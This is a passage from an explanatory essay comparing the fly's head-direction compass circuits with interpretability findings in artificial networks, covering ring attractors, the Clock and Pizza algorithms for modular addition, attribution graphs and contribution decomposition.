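| 150° left of it | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Directly away from it | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.00 |

In 23 flies, the difference between the right and left signals roughly followed this sine curve. The genetic line labelled both PFL2 and PFL3 neurons, so the measurement could not fully separate their activity. The researchers attributed the signal to PFL3 because it was strongest near the goal, whereas PFL2 neurons labelled alone were most active when the fly faced away.

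The last row of the table shows that a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no command to turn, a fault engineers know from steering devices. Real flies don't get stuck there, and they turned no more slowly after the scene jumped by 180° than after it jumped by 90°. Westeinde and colleagues explain this with PFL2 neurons, which are most active at this heading and connect to both sides of the steering system. In their model, PFL2 input amplifies small differences between right and left, so a slight deviation from this heading is enough to start a fast turn.

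Because each PFL2 neuron connects to both sides, earlier proposals held that these cells make the fly walk forward faster. But when Westeinde and colleagues stimulated them, walking flies turned and stepped backwards. The wiring had correctly implied that PFL2 neurons don't determine whether the fly turns left or right, but researchers had to stimulate them to learn what they do.

PFL3 neurons contact the descending neuron DNa02 directly. Rayshubskiy and colleagues traced indirect routes through two cell types, DNa03 and LAL010, which excite DNa02 on the same side. PFL3 neurons also connect to cells positioned to inhibit DNa02 on the opposite side, so when DNa02 activity rises on one side, it should fall on the other. This would help the fly turn, because its turning speed is proportional to the difference in activity between the two DNa02 cells.

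Rayshubskiy and colleagues found that silencing DNa02 on both sides did not change the flies' rotational speed. Activating it on one side biased the flies towards that side, but only slightly. This is probably because many descending neurons contribute to turning and the fly can rotate by moving its legs in several ways. The wiring shows that DNa02 receives signals from the compass, and its activity predicts compass-guided turns, but it is not the only pathway that controls the legs.

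A downstream neuron can also respond to a signal that the animal doesn't act on. When a fly stood still, DNa02 responded to a simulated smell on one side with almost the same change in firing as during walking, but the fly made no detectable turn.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Synapse counts are only a rough guide to how strongly one cell affects another. Theory suggests that a visual ring neuron should inhibit some EPG neurons less than others, leaving a trough in the inhibition where the bump can settle. Turner-Evans and colleagues found about the same number of synapses in every part of the ring they traced. Yet a visible stripe raised overall EPG activity in normal flies and reduced it when they blocked EPG output, which they take as a sign that the trough exists. The synapses may differ in strength, or the trough may be in parts of the ring they did not trace.

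Simulations in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) show how much these unmeasured strengths matter. Liu modelled 155 compass neurons with their real connections and tried 400 combinations of six quantities that the wiring doesn't fix, such as the overall strength of excitation and inhibition. The circuit held a bump in darkness in 42% of the combinations. This fell to 10% with the P-EN connections shuffled, 5% with the Δ7 outputs shuffled, and 0% with the whole circuit rewired. The real arrangement therefore matters, but it still failed to hold a heading in most of the combinations.

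The exact weights can matter even more in a trained model. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) trained networks on the compass wiring of four flies. The networks became nearly perfect ring attractors, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6°. Changing all the weights by 1% increased the errors to between 10 and 28°. Settings trained on one fly's wiring gave errors close to chance (90°) when applied to another's. When applied to a version of the same fly's wiring that included more of its weak connections, they gave errors of 13 to 74°.

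The fly's own compass seems less fragile, because it drifts only gradually in darkness. The model's fragility comes partly from training for accuracy alone. Networks trained with noise coped better with altered weights but held the heading less precisely. A model that works on a real wiring diagram is therefore weak evidence that the fly's circuit works the same way, because training may have produced a solution that no living brain could maintain.

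Different wiring can also produce the same dynamics. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* describes working models of the fly compass in which the inhibition comes from either the ring neurons or the Δ7 neurons. In larval zebrafish, Petrucco and colleagues found that the compass neurons inhibit one another. In the ring equation, the connection between two neurons is −J0 + J1 cos(θ_i − θ_j). With J0 = 5 and J1 = 4, it is −1 between neurons that prefer the same direction and −9 between neurons that prefer opposite directions. Every connection is inhibitory, but because J1 is above 2, a steady common input still produces a bump that can rest anywhere.

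Despite these differences, the two species may move the bump in the same way. Bernstein Network (2026) describes a long-standing theory in which a ring of heading cells works with two other rings, one sensitive to clockwise turns and one to anticlockwise turns. In the fly, these rings are anatomically separate. In *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical test to distinguish the competing theories and applied it to both animals. They concluded that flies and zebrafish have converged on the multi-ring solution.

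Efficiency may explain the convergence. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculates the best input for rotating a bump in a ring of 25 neurons. That input increases ahead of the bump and decreases behind it, a pattern that two opposed groups of shifter cells can provide.

In 2023 Langdon, Genkin and Engel argued that neuroscientists need to connect two explanations of behaviour, one based on which cells connect to which and the other on the shape, or manifold, that the population's activity traces. Many different circuits could produce a ring in the activity, and one circuit could produce several kinds of activity, depending on its synaptic strengths. The fly's compass is their clear example of a match, because the ring in the activity mirrors a ring of cells. Responses in most brain areas are too mixed for this, so the three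 researchers suggest looking for connections between whole patterns of activity instead of between single cells. By joining the two descriptions, an experimenter can also work out which connection to cut and what should happen to the activity and the behaviour.

### Circles in networks whose weights are known

Researchers can inspect every weight in an artificial network, so they don't have to estimate connection strengths from synapse counts. But a transformer's wiring diagram rules out far fewer connections than a brain's does. A component can't read from later layers or later positions in the text, but almost any later component can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream, so it is more useful to measure how strongly it does. If one component writes along a direction w and another reads along a direction r, the direct link between them is proportional to r · w. If this value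 is near zero, the second component reads little directly from the first, although other components may still pass the information on.

Small networks trained on modular addition became an early model case. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that added two numbers and gave the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50 the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. They found that the network places each number a on several circles, at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 360°/113. It then combines the coordinates of the two numbers:

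cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The network scores each possible answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles. At the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the score is as high as possible. The network uses five circles with different step sizes, which together separate the right answer from its neighbours, as the circles of the number helix do in larger models.

Three kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. The weights that encode the inputs and produce the outputs were concentrated on the same few circles. The activations of most feed-forward neurons fitted the products of sines and cosines that the formula requires. Removing any of the five circles made the network perform worse, while removing the components outside all five made it perform slightly better.

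Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found similar networks that add by averaging the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock face, the point midway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives 8. The point midway between 6 and 8 lies towards 7, and doubling gives 14, or 2 o'clock. The sum 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint lies towards 1, opposite 7, so the network has to give the same answer for opposite directions. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock.

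A probe would find the numbers on circles in both kinds of network, but the networks differ in how the score depends on the two inputs. The midpoint's distance from the centre is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, gets a weaker signal from a circle when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on it. When Zhong and colleagues made attention uniform, so that both inputs always had equal weight, the networks tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

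PFL3 neurons also add two arrows and respond to the length of the result, which depends on the angle between the arrows. This dependence is useful because it measures how far the fly's heading is from its goal, but in a Pizza network it is a nuisance that the other circles have to make up for.

### Tracing larger models

Nobody can read a large language model's algorithm from its weights in this way, because the same neurons take part in many computations. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* simplifies the problem by building an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. It runs the prompt through an interpretable replacement model, whose features stand in for the feed-forward blocks, and keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original model's run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Extra terms in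 the graph account for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce.

For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to the answer, Austin. If the graph is right, swapping the Texas features for California ones should change the answer to Sacramento. When Anthropic's researchers swapped them in the original model, the answer changed to Sacramento.

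On ordinary text, the method's best replacement for one of the models chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graphs don't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Anthropic's researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts may have been the easier ones, so a clear graph for one prompt is poor evidence about how the model handles others.

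Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with contribution decomposition*, start from a unit's effect on the output instead of its activity alone. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution is

contribution = activation × change in output per unit change in activation

The small copying network from the debate over subspace patching shows what this adds. Its hidden activations are x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second plus the third. With an input of 5, multiplying each activation by its output weight gives 5 × 0, 0 × 2 and 5 × 1, or 0, 0 and 5. The whole output therefore comes from the third unit. The first unit holds a perfectly decodable copy of the input but contributes nothing because its output weight is 0. The second has a nonzero weight and could affect the output, but its activation is 0.

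This simple product can mislead when a response is nonlinear. If two units can each drive an output to its maximum alone, a small change in either has no effect, so both get a contribution of zero. Melander and colleagues mostly used integrated gradients, which averages the effect over ten steps between a baseline and the real input. This reduces the problem, although the intermediate inputs may not resemble natural ones.

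They applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images and trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder reconstructed the contributions well, with an average R² of 0.85. To test the groups, they removed the 2% of channels that mattered most for recognising black widow spiders. Accuracy on images of these spiders fell sharply, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. Across the 1,000 image classes, choosing channels by contribution worked better than choosing them by activation, especially in the middle layers.

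The advantage over activations also held in a vision transformer, but removing channels was less effective there than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues suspect they combined the contributions of different image patches in a way that doesn't suit transformers. For language models, they have analysed only how the method scales, so nobody yet knows how well it identifies the representations those models use.
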